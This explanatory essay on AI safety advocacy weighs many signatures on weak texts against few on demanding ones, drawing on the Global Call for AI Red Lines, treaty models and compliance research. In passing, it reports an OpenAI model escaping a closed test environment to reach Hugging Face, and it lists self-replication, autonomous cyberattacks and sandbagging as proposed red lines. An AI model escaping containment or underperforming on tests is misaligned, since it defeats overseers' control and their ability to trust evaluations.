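# Many signatures on a weak text or few on a strong one: two strategies for AI safety advocates

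## What broad endorsements and demanding commitments are

Efforts to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have so far relied largely on open letters, summit declarations, company pledges and a small number of treaties. Most of these texts concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their drafters are concerned about harms ranging from help with building biological weapons to the loss of human control over AI systems. The drafters also have to find signers, which is harder when a text demands more.

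Suppose an advocacy group is circulating a draft among diplomats. One clause requires each government that signs to stop companies on its territory from further training any model that has failed an outside safety test. Forty governments will sign if the group removes that clause, but only six if it stays. The group can take the forty signatures and hope to hold the signers to the remaining language later, or it can keep the clause, start with six, and try to bring in the rest afterwards. Both options have defenders among AI safety advocates.

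### Breadth and depth

Breadth is how many of the relevant states or companies accept a text, and what share of frontier AI development they account for. The share matters as much as the count. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, so a declaration signed by a hundred other countries would still be narrow. A holdout is a state or company that matters to the problem but does not accept the text.

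Depth is how far a text makes its signers depart from what they would have done without it. A government that promises to keep a law it already has gives up nothing. Since nobody can observe what signers would have done otherwise, advocates drafting a text can only estimate its depth. Even years later, they may learn little about it from a high rate of compliance.

An agreement can be binding, precise or verified without being demanding. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding law, though its negotiators put no verification measures in it. A reader commenting on *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, quoted a historical account in which the United States had destroyed its offensive biological weapons before it signed, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret programme straight afterwards. If that account is right,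 the binding treaty changed little of what either superpower was doing at the time.

A precisely worded commitment isn't necessarily demanding. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but governments have continued to use AI for mass surveillance. A commitment that is easy to verify can also demand little. An inspector can easily confirm that a company published a safety document by 1 March, but publishing it may have taken one employee a week.

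A voluntary rule can be costly to keep. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War that restricted the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the company refused to drop either restriction, according to the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal to governments. McGill University describes the restrictions as two "red lines" that the company had set for itself. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic would give up money to keep its rule, but weaker evidence that the rule had depth in the strict sense, because the same executives might have refused without a written rule.

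A similar doubt surrounds OpenAI's partial pause in training in August 2026. In *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), urged Anthropic to pause as well. Segerie dismissed publishing a safety standard instead as "cheap talk" and argued that a pause means giving something up. Another commenter guessed that OpenAI had given up very little, because its training was producing models too badly behaved to sell. If so, OpenAI would have stopped anyway and the pause had almost no depth.

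An endorsement is public support for a text that sets no specific, checkable duty for the signer. A commitment is a promise, legally binding or not, that is specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the signer kept it. Commitments can be trivial, as with the safety document due on 1 March. Advocates of the narrow course want commitments that are demanding as well as checkable.

### Five questions to ask of a text

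A reader can separate endorsements from commitments by putting five questions to the wording:

1. Does it name a specific act that someone must perform or refrain from?
2. Does it name who is responsible?
3. Does it set a deadline, or an event that triggers the duty?
4. Does it provide a way to check?
5. Does anything happen to a signer who fails?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety policy, is a useful example. It covers, among other cases, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Once OpenAI has such a model, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This commitment states clearly who must act, what they must do, and which capability triggers the requirement. It is much weaker on who checks compliance and how firmly it binds OpenAI, since the company runs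 the tests itself and can rewrite the framework when it chooses.

A text that passes all five questions is a commitment, but not necessarily a deep one. To judge its depth, advocates still have to estimate what the signer would have done anyway.

### How each strategy is supposed to work

The broad strategy starts with many governments or companies signing a mild text. Officials and journalists then come to treat its wording as the normal standard. Critics quote that wording at signers who fall short of it. This is called entrapment, which means using an actor's earlier public words to make later inaction or contradiction damaging to it. In the end the signers change their policy.

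Dropping the hard clause brings in more signatures only if that clause was what kept reluctant parties from signing. The wording becomes a standard only if someone keeps repeating it after the summit. Advocates are likely to miss the clause they gave up when critics quote the text against a signer, because critics can show a contradiction only if the wording is definite. Even then, the signer will change its policy only if it dislikes the embarrassment more than the new policy, and a company that expects enormous revenue from its next model can tolerate a good deal of embarrassment.

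The narrow strategy has fewer steps, but each requires more of the participants. A few states or companies accept demanding duties, they keep them, and others then join or come under pressure to join. The founding group has to include at least one member that the duties would constrain. States with no frontier company could ban dangerous training and give up almost nothing, but the ban would have almost no effect. Members also need a way to check compliance, and competition from outside must not make the duties ruinous. Staying out then has to become worse than joining, perhaps because members close their markets or public contracts to holdouts. If that never happens, the members will have slowed themselves down while the holdouts carry on.

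### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines shows how far a campaign can get with the first steps of the broad strategy. CeSIA organised it with The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025.

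In this debate, a red line is a specific AI behaviour or use that is completely off limits. The Call's signers warn that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities, and they foresee dangers including engineered pandemics, large-scale manipulation and mass unemployment. They add that many experts expect human control to become harder to maintain. They urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

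Measured against the five questions, the Call is an endorsement, because it has a firm deadline but little else. The signers ask governments in general to reach an agreement, but they don't specify its contents, and they leave verification and enforcement to that future agreement. A government that ignores the appeal faces no consequences, and the signers commit to nothing themselves.

The launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The organisers now count more than 300 individuals, more than 90 organisations and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" but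 signed anyway because he thought too little had been done about the risks.

The list lacks the kind of breadth that matters for an agreement. Most of the politicians on it had left office, and no government signed. Senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* noted that the three companies' chief executives did not. The Chinese developer Z.ai is a rare case of a company that builds large models and signed as an organisation. A chief scientist's signature may be strong evidence of what that scientist believes, but it doesn't commit the employer, and critics cannot quote it against a state.

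Governments discussed the subject that same week at a session of the UN Security Council, where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the Call. According to Segerie, almost every member favoured some regulation or red line. China's representative called it essential that AI remain under human control, and France's opposed letting autonomous weapons make life-and-death decisions. The United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI. None of these speeches bound a government to the Call, but they are closer to broad support among states than anything on the signature page.

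With under four weeks of 2026 left, governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 7 September, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, was still asking countries to agree on red lines, and he asked the Human Rights Council "where is the action?", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That would put the framework near the end of 2027.

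The organisers planned for less than their text demanded. In the questions and answers published with it, they set a goal for the end of 2026 of either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement from willing states to launch them. An operational agreement with enforcement would have to come later. The closest equivalent to the ministerial statement came in September 2026, when the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. It is hard to know how much the Call contributed to this. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that one of its models broke out of a closed test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that incident alone may have been enough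 to prompt the leaders.

Some people close to the campaign had moved towards smaller steps within three months of the launch. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises a closed session in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries. Participants broadly preferred to build red lines into procurement rules, financing terms and sector regulation through existing coalitions, rather than wait for an ambitious treaty. Many also warned that red lines would become purely symbolic without technical means of verification. The participants were a selected group and the organiser wrote the summary, but the organiser had good reason to report any enthusiasm for a treaty.

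### The dispute over vagueness

The sharpest criticism of the Call came from people who share its worries. On LessWrong, the commenter habryka was glad overall that the project existed but complained that a campaign for red lines had failed to propose a single concrete one. The text reminded habryka of an appeal for AI governance that urges governments to make sure the governance is good.

Segerie replied that the breadth was intentional, because exact wording had to be worked out in a dedicated negotiation and including a specific line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The core team was unsure how to word the lines, and Segerie thought some of the candidate wordings would have done net harm. The organisers similarly left out the word "extinction" because most of the heads of state and organisations would otherwise have refused to sign, and wrote about losing meaningful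 human control instead.

In March 2024, scientists including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and called for red lines, as *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records. Their red lines included autonomous replication, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they also put the burden on developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the lines. Transformer reported that many of them later signed the Global Call. Concrete wording had evidently not deterred the scientists, so the Global Call's vaguer wording in 2025 probably won the signatures of politicians and institutions.

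Segerie also pointed habryka to the examples that the organisers list outside the main text, such as a ban on systems that replicate themselves without human authorisation, but habryka thought these did not help because they had no clear trigger. To show this, habryka invented three bad red lines in the same style, on job losses, misinformation and data centres' water use, and could find no difference in form between them and the organisers' examples. Segerie answered that a threshold can be arbitrary and still useful, as in nuclear and aviation safety, which rest on a tolerated probability of catastrophe that somebody simply had to pick. This is a fair defence of thresholds but not of the Call's wording, because people in those industries did pick a number and write it down.

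The most relevant objection to the broad strategy comes from habryka, who warned of confusion and conflict later, when people who thought they had signed quite different things find out what the lines are. Segerie granted that this might be right and that the negotiation could be painful, but replied that states have negotiated treaties before. Segerie also counted about 300 media mentions as a gain even if no policy followed.

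David Manheim, another LessWrong writer, doubts that better drafting would be enough. Manheim favours red lines only if they are backed by enforcement, and compares unenforced ones to a "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign that a reservoir's managers move further down as the water falls. On this view, advocates who see no way to get red lines enforced should stop drawing them.

Segerie had told habryka that drawing concrete lines was the next step, and the organisers have since partly done so. Their example on cyberattacks originally covered the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. It now specifies, among other things, fully autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure and the discovery of software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. The text that more than 300 people signed is unchanged, and the organisers still say that the campaign does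 not focus on endorsing any specific red line.

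## Whether adding signatories makes an agreement weaker

An advocacy group that gives up a hard clause to gain thirty-four more governments assumes that an agreement must be weaker to attract more signatories. The political scientist Arild Underdal gave the standard reason for this in 1980, in a book on fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. If states can act together only when every significant party agrees, he wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". He called this the "law of the least ambitious program".

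The law rests on three assumptions, which Hovi and Sprinz set out in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006): a decision needs the consent of every state it would apply to, governments judge a proposal by the consequences they expect from it, and each government counts only its own gains and losses. Underdal accepted that persuasion, payment or political pressure can sometimes shift a reluctant government, but thought the system favours whoever opposes a new measure.

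Consensus is common. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, states used unanimity or consensus in 79% of cases, although the formal rules prescribed it in only 47%. But one country's refusal does not always block an agreement. In 1998 Underdal limited his law to pivotal parties, those the agreement cannot do without. Even a superpower may not be pivotal, since the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases entered into force after the United States had repudiated it. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, proposed getting around Underdal's law by negotiating among fewer countries and choosing the most important ones.

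A veto can also protect an ambitious rule once it exists. Under the convention on trade in endangered species, banning trade in a species takes two-thirds of the votes, and so does lifting the ban, so just over a third of the members can keep a ban in place. AI summit declarations lack this protection, because the next host can start from a fresh draft and a government that dislikes the old wording can decline to repeat it.

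### Five states and one lake

Suppose five states pollute the same lake, and their governments would accept cuts of at most 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units. If all five must make the same cut, the least willing state limits everyone to 2, for a total of 10. Without that state, the other four can agree on 4 each. The table shows what happens as the group repeatedly drops its least willing member.

| Members, by the largest cut each would accept | Uniform cut | Total under the uniform rule | Total if each cuts its own maximum |
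|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 4, 6, 8, 10 | 4 | 16 | 28 |
| 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| 8, 10 | 8 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under a uniform rule, a group of three achieves the largest total cut, 18. Each member of a group of two cuts more, but two members are too few to match that total. If each state can cut by a different amount, the full group does best, with a total of 30. The most reluctant government then has no reason to block its neighbours' larger cuts, because those cuts clean its water too.

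The table's results depend heavily on two assumptions: that outsiders do nothing and that no state's offer depends on what the others do. If outsiders would make half their maximum cut anyway, the best uniform agreement has only two members, with a total cut of 22. If instead factories move to the states outside, and each outsider pollutes 3 units more as a result, four members do best, with a net cut of 13. If each outsider adds more than 6 units, the weak rule covering all five states achieves a larger net cut than an agreement among any smaller group.

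The trade-off can also return when states commit to different levels. Suppose no government will cut more than twice as much as the least willing member, because its voters would resent it or its industry would lose business. If all five states join, they cut 2, 4, 4, 4 and 4, a total of 18. If the least willing state stays out, the other four cut 4, 6, 8 and 8, a total of 26. But offers that depend on one another can also help cooperation. In the theoretical model of *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements*, countries that tie their own cuts to those of others reduce emissions by more than they would without an agreement.

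### Gilligan's model

The difference between 10 and 30 in the table's top row is central to Michael Gilligan's argument in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004). Gilligan was answering George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who had recommended that agreements start with few members. In their model, members vote on a single level of policy for the whole group. With eleven states and simple majority voting, the sixth most willing state gets its preferred level. With only the five most willing, the third does. Adding reluctant members weakens the rule even though nobody has a veto in this version, because everyone has to follow the same rule.

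Gilligan let the levels differ. Each state *i* sets a policy *x*ᵢ, such as the amount it pollutes, and has an ideal level *z*ᵢ for itself. It would like everyone else to pollute nothing. Its utility is

*U*ᵢ = −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² − Σ *x*ⱼ²,

where the sum runs over all the other states. The first term is what the state loses by departing from its own ideal, and the second is the harm from its neighbours. Without a treaty each state pollutes at its ideal level, although all of them could gain from mutual cuts.

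A state chosen at random then proposes a treaty, which lists the states to invite and a separate pollution level for each. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round, and a proposer is again chosen at random. Once every invited state accepts, the members are tempted to cheat in every period. If one does, the others return to their old pollution levels for a set time. The proposer therefore has to offer each member enough to make it both sign and comply, and has no reason to offer more.

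The proposer invites every state. Gilligan also proved that adding a member never makes the treaty more lenient for the other invited states, and can make it stricter. The proposer may allow itself somewhat more pollution, but not enough to cancel the gain.

In Gilligan's numerical example, four willing states each have an ideal emissions level of 1 unit and a fifth, reluctant state has an ideal level of 2, so they emit 6 units in total without a treaty. If all five join, the proposer emits 0.51, the three other willing states 0.11 each, and the reluctant state 1.34, for a total of 2.18. If the four willing states exclude the fifth, it still emits 2, the three willing states other than the proposer emit 0.33 each, and the total is 3.47. The reluctant state's concession makes the treaty worth more to the others, so the proposer can ask more of them.

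The reluctant state would still prefer to stay outside, benefiting from the others' cuts and making none. It signs only because Gilligan assumed that one refusal stops the whole treaty for that round. Gilligan acknowledged this limitation, since real treaties usually take effect without every relevant state. The limitation is serious for AI, because a holdout could benefit from its rivals' restraint without restraining itself. *Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004) started from the same problem, that in standard models ambitious targets encourage so much free-riding that only small groups hold together. Gilligan's proof therefore gives advocates little reason to expect a reluctant state to join, but it does show that such a state's membership need not weaken the other members' commitments.

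The result covers problems in which each state's conduct harms the others and each can set its own level. Gilligan modelled the case where outsiders share the benefits, as with cleaner air, and expected the same result where members can withhold them, as with lower tariffs. The result does not cover policies that have to be the same for everyone. A currency union, for example, has one money supply, and European governments argued over whether a "hard core" should go ahead without the rest. When a single policy applies to all members, the agreed level in Gilligan's model is a weighted average of the levels they each prefer, and sometimes no treaty that includes everyone is possible.

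### What trade and environmental agreements show

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began operating in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Both worked by consensus and kept adding members. In the draft paper *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) asked whether membership did less for trade as more countries joined. They used a gravity model, a standard statistical tool for explaining how much one country imports from another. Their main dataset has 681,086 observations, each covering one country's imports from another in one year between 1948 and 2012. They controlled for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance, and for anything that changed a country's trade with all its partners in a given year.

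When GATT had ten members in 1948, joint membership was associated with about 20% more trade (a coefficient of 0.18). The effect shrank as countries joined, and past about 60 members, around 1964, the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. For the WTO, they report a coefficient of 0.39 at 98 members in 1995, or about 48% more trade, and no significant effect once membership neared 148 in 2005. Their printed coefficients imply a larger starting effect of about 0.67, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it declines whichever figure is used.

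The decline in the WTO's effect also appeared when Bearce and colleagues changed the method and the data, but the decline in the GATT's effect was less robust. When they used an estimator that keeps pairs of countries that did not trade, they found no significant GATT effect at any size, and so no trade-off.

Even on the main results, the WTO with 98 members did more for trade than the GATT with ten. Governments had renegotiated the rules in between, and a country that lost a dispute could no longer block the ruling alone. Bearce and colleagues attribute the deal to pressure from the United States and the European Community on other members. A large membership evidently did not prevent a deeper agreement when the members with the largest markets insisted on one.

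One explanation for the later decline is that consensus made new rules hard to agree on and old ones hard to enforce. The enforcement part is weak for the GATT. A losing country could already block a ruling when there were ten members, so adding fifty more did not create the problem.

A larger problem with reading the decline as a trade-off is that the study measures the average effect on a pair of members, which can fall without any member doing less. If the states in the five-state example join in order of willingness, each at its own level, the average cut falls from 10 to 6 while the total rises from 10 to 30. Something similar may have happened in trade. *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly But Unevenly* (Subramanian and Wei, 2003) found that membership of the two bodies was associated with a large increase in trade for industrial countries, but not for developing ones. If later members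 took on lighter duties, they would have lowered the average without making the founders more protectionist. However, Bearce and colleagues point out that entry terms have tended to become stricter over time.

Membership also grew almost every year, which makes it hard to separate the effect of having more members from the effect of time. The statistical controls account for changes in a country's overall trade, but not for a gradual decline in the benefit of membership, which could have happened because, for instance, the easiest tariff cuts came first.

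Chacha and Nussipov (2021), in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, compared 234 trade agreements. They found that first agreements among several states were shallower when more states joined, because larger groups have more varied preferences. As they expected, this trade-off was absent from follow-up agreements, which they attribute to what members learn from the first pact. It was also absent when a regional bloc negotiated with an outsider, since the bloc settles its differences internally and the talks resemble a deal between two parties. The result for follow-ups may make large groups look more effective than they are, because states that got nothing from a first agreement are unlikely to negotiate a second. Governments are still writing their first agreements on AI, so the less encouraging finding about first agreements is the relevant one.

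Advocates also need to know which clauses deter signers. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), counted ratifications of 211 environmental treaties up to 2006 and coded what each treaty contained. Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications than otherwise similar ones. Provisions for monitoring or enforcement made no significant difference, while procedures for settling disputes were associated with 29% more ratifications. Treaties that offered help to developing countries had more than seven times as many ratifications as otherwise similar treaties that did not.

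That last figure probably overstates what aid can achieve. Drafters offer such help when they want members worldwide, whereas the data also include regional texts, such as a European convention on transporting animals. The finding on monitoring also calls for caution, because Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a provision existed, and they concede that many may be nominal. Governments may not object to monitoring that is too weak to detect violations. Still, an advocate who removes monitoring before anyone has objected to it may be giving up a provision that would have deterred few signatories.

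### Which AI duties can differ between signers

Money is the easiest contribution to vary between members. Governments can pay different amounts into a fund for safety research, and the largest donor loses nothing when a small one joins. Testing can vary in a similar way, since a country with a well-staffed institute could test models for the group while others lend experts or pay for computing time. If every signer had to supply the same number of testers, the requirement could be no higher than the poorest could meet. A broad agreement on funding or testing can therefore require a lot from the members able to do most.

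Members can report different amounts, but the form of their reports can vary much less. A government whose companies train frontier models could be required to file frequent reports on test results and accidents, while a government without such companies could report only on the systems its hospitals and power grid use. But both need the same definition of an accident, or nobody can compare their reports. A reluctant member can hold out for a loose definition, so the usual trade-off between more signatories and a stronger text applies here too.

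A ban on a capability is harder still. Suppose the signers forbid the release of any model that could guide a novice through building a biological weapon. If four of five capable developers obey and the fifth publishes its model for anyone to download, people everywhere can copy it. The other four will at best have delayed access to the capability. Unlike with a pollution limit, a state can't usefully adopt a weaker version of this rule.

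Other bans keep part of their value when someone stays out. If the fear is that a developer will lose control of a system during training, each developer that stops removes one possible source of the accident. It is better for two developers out of five to stop than for none to, provided the other three don't speed up or hire the staff who become available. But competing developers are also likely to make their offers depend on one another. A company that would stop if all its rivals did may refuse to stop alone, and its government may refuse on its behalf. This is the version of the five-state example in which each state will go only so far beyond the least willing, and letting each signer choose its own level doesn't solve the problem.

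A ban depends most on the least willing state that could break it. Governments without a frontier company do not weaken a strict ban by joining, because they give up so little. Those with the electricity and land for large data centres may become pivotal later, because developers could move there to escape the ban. The agreement could usefully require these governments to refuse to host training that the ban forbids elsewhere.

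Separate duties carry a risk if governments write their own, because they could list what they already do. In Gilligan's model, the states bargain over every member's level, and the reluctant state still has to cut its pollution by a third. Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, each government chose its own target. Within days, Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, asked whether 195 states had been able to agree because they had to do very little.

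The group with forty possible signers could therefore apply its clause on failed safety tests only to the states where frontier developers train their models, and negotiate other duties for the rest, such as paying for tests or refusing to host banned training. That would work if most of the thirty-four objectors have no frontier developer and dislike the clause for its cost or intrusion on their sovereignty, but not if they include the governments whose companies train the models.

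## Why high compliance can say little about an agreement's effect

Suppose the advocacy group settles on a text, and two years later a reviewer finds that nine in ten signers are doing what it requires. Those signers could have been doing the same things before they signed, so the group could not conclude from this figure alone that the text works. Scholars of international law and politics have argued since the early 1990s about how often high compliance comes about this way.

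### The managerial view

In their 1993 article *On Compliance*, the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly keep their treaties and seldom break them deliberately. They argued that failures to comply more often result from ambiguous wording, a government's lack of capacity to do what it promised, or social and economic changes it could not control.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, called the scholars who hold this view the managerial school. Managerialists distrust punishment because only major powers can impose sanctions on their own, and sanctions work mostly against weak states. Retaliation can also hurt members that have kept the rules, or start a long series of reprisals over a minor breach. Managerialists would rather improve dispute settlement, pay for technical help, and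 make each state's conduct visible to the others. They think visibility matters most, because a government has less to gain from cheating if it expects others to notice, even if nobody will punish it.

The broad strategy for AI depends on something like this being true. If it is, a mild text with many signers, regular reports and some technical help could change policy without penalties.

### The reply: states choose what to promise

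Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance is high but denied that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They imagined a school board member who supports cutting music budgets and goes to concerts to count the mistakes. The orchestras in her district rehearse 75% less than before, yet they make as few mistakes as those in a district that cut nothing. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but she overlooks that orchestras with less time to rehearse choose easier pieces. Governments likewise choose what goes into a treaty, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

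High compliance can result from a selection effect, in which the governments that sign are the ones that would have complied anyway. This can happen because drafters write a rule that everyone already meets, or because governments sign only the rules that suit them.

Deep agreements are harder to keep because they make cheating more attractive. Two states with the utility function from Gilligan's model would each pollute 1 unit without a treaty. If both cut pollution by 0.1, each is better off by 0.18, and either could gain another 0.01 by returning to its old level while the other complies. If both cut by 0.2, the benefit less than doubles, to 0.32, while the extra gain from cheating quadruples, to 0.04.

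The other members can offset the temptation by threatening to stop cooperating for a while. Cheating then does not pay as long as

*g* ≤ *b*(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ),

where *g* is what a state gains by cheating for one period, *b* is what it loses in each period of punishment, *T* is the number of those periods, and *δ* is the value a government puts on the next period relative to this one. Downs and colleagues set *δ* at 0.95 in a model of two states that start with tariffs of 100%. With two periods of punishment the sum in brackets is about 1.85, which is enough to support a 5% cut in tariffs. If the punishment never ends, the sum is 19, and the deepest cut that the threat can support is still only about 37%.

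Shallow treaties therefore need little enforcement. If governments wrote mostly shallow treaties, researchers would find high compliance and few punishments, as the managerialists did. Rare punishment is also weak evidence that enforcement is unnecessary, since governments don't have to carry out a threat that deters violations.

### How far the record supports the reply

Arms control offers examples of shallow treaties. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of intercontinental missile launchers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish those under construction. Their 1979 agreement, SALT II, cut the number of launchers and bombers but allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50–70%.

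Downs and colleagues conceded that some later treaties look deep but have no enforcement provisions, including the one that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe. But they argued that this depth is measured against the plans of a Soviet system that no longer exists. Their argument is weak for the missile treaty, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

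The managerial account of violations, which is that they result from vague wording or a lack of capacity, is weaker. Neither cause explains why Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each 20% larger than announced under the naval treaty that the major powers negotiated in Washington in the 1920s.

Oil tankers are a case of high compliance with a costly rule. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but they discharged between three and thirty times the limit. Governments then required separate ballast tanks. Compliance was almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. The transparency of the new rule fits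 the managerialists' view, but owners also stood to lose a lot of money if they broke it.

The broadest evidence is in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998). Downs and two colleagues searched for enforcement provisions in the 50 multilateral environmental agreements in a UN register that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had none, or only non-binding arbitration, and five were too vague to classify with confidence. The other ten referred to specific sanctions or a procedure for imposing them, to fines, or to enforcement in domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement's depth by comparing members' behavior at signing with published accounts of what the agreement had changed since. The correlation between depth and enforcement was 0.74 (1 would be perfect), significant at the 1% level.

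That correlation is strong, but the depth score shares a weakness that Downs and colleagues had found in compliance rates, which is that it can include changes that might have happened anyway. It counts every change since signing that published accounts credited to an agreement. For example, Downs explains in the same article that a ban on oil-based drilling fluids owed much to the arrival of water-based ones. The correlation also depends heavily on the ten to fifteen agreements that may have had some real enforcement, since most of the 50 had none.

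Even a sound correlation would not prove that penalties produce deep cooperation. Downs claims only that governments tend to attach penalties to deep agreements, presumably because they think penalties are needed. To find out whether governments are right, researchers would have to compare deep agreements with and without enforcement, and few deep agreements lack it. Those with weak enforcement have often worked poorly. For example, members of eleven international fisheries commissions widely broke the ambitious rules they had agreed to.

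Downs also doubts that ambiguity is usually an accident. If it were, governments would clear it up as soon as a dispute revealed it. Negotiators often leave wording vague because they could not agree on anything clearer, and a government can later cite the vagueness as an excuse. If governments signed a vague AI declaration for that reason, a technical committee cannot fix the wording, because the original disagreement will come back.

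### One hundred states

Selection alone can produce a large gap in compliance between states that sign a treaty and states that don't. Suppose 60 of 100 states already meet a standard when a treaty opens for signature. Of those 60, 54 sign, as do 6 of the other 40, and no state changes its behaviour. The standard is then met by 90% of signatories and 15% of non-signatories, although the treaty has had no effect.

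| | Sign | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Already meet the standard | 54 | 6 |
| Do not meet it | 6 | 34 |
| Share complying | 54 of 60 (90%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |

Anyone who compared signers with non-signers would find a difference of 75 percentage points in compliance and might wrongly credit the treaty with it. The difference disappears after accounting for earlier behaviour. Among the 60 states that already met the standard, signers and non-signers comply equally, and none of the other 40 states complies.

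Now suppose the treaty does persuade the 6 reluctant signers to change. Compliance among signers rises to 100% and the gap to 85 points, although the treaty has changed the behavior of only 6 of its 60 members. The reviewer would learn more about the treaty's effect from those 6 states than from the other 54.

A low compliance rate can mislead too. Suppose another treaty sets a standard that no state yet meets, 20 states sign it, and 10 of them reach it. Half the members are in breach, but the treaty has changed more behaviour than either version of the first. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, defines compliance as conformity with a rule and effectiveness as the degree to which the rule brings about the desired change. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch,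 and compliance was nearly perfect, apart from Soviet catches later found to have been falsified. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their factories had stopped producing.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. If governments with bad records sign human rights treaties for show, signers will look worse than they should, and a real improvement may go unnoticed.

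### The test case: Article VIII of the IMF

The most detailed debate about selection concerns Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A government that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for current transactions. If a company owes money abroad for imports or interest, the government must let it obtain the foreign currency to pay. Governments short of foreign currency are often tempted to refuse.

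The clause is suitable for a test because IMF members can put off accepting it indefinitely but cannot withdraw once they accept. The IMF neither rewards those who accept nor directly punishes those who don't, and it rarely penalises a breach. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that the promise still constrains governments because it gives investors a clear standard and regular information, so a government that breaks it damages its reputation and may lose business to its neighbours.

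The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Signers restricted payments in 26% of observations (350 of 1,354) and non-signers in 76% (1,326 of 1,746). When Simmons controlled for economic conditions and the time since a country last had restrictions, signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, about half the raw difference of 50 points.

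von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, suspected that much of the remaining effect was selection as well. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, and the fall began about four years before they signed. In those four years their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of existing members. The IMF had encouraged this pattern, since it usually pressed governments to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions.

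Controls cannot account for factors nobody has measured, such as a government's determination to open its economy. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for whether a country signs, one for whether a signer restricts payments, and one for whether a non-signer does. The model allows the unexplained part of the first equation to be correlated with the unexplained parts of the other two. For signers the correlation was −0.53, meaning that the unmeasured factors that led countries to sign also made them less likely to restrict payments. After adjusting for this, von Stein estimated that signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after that.

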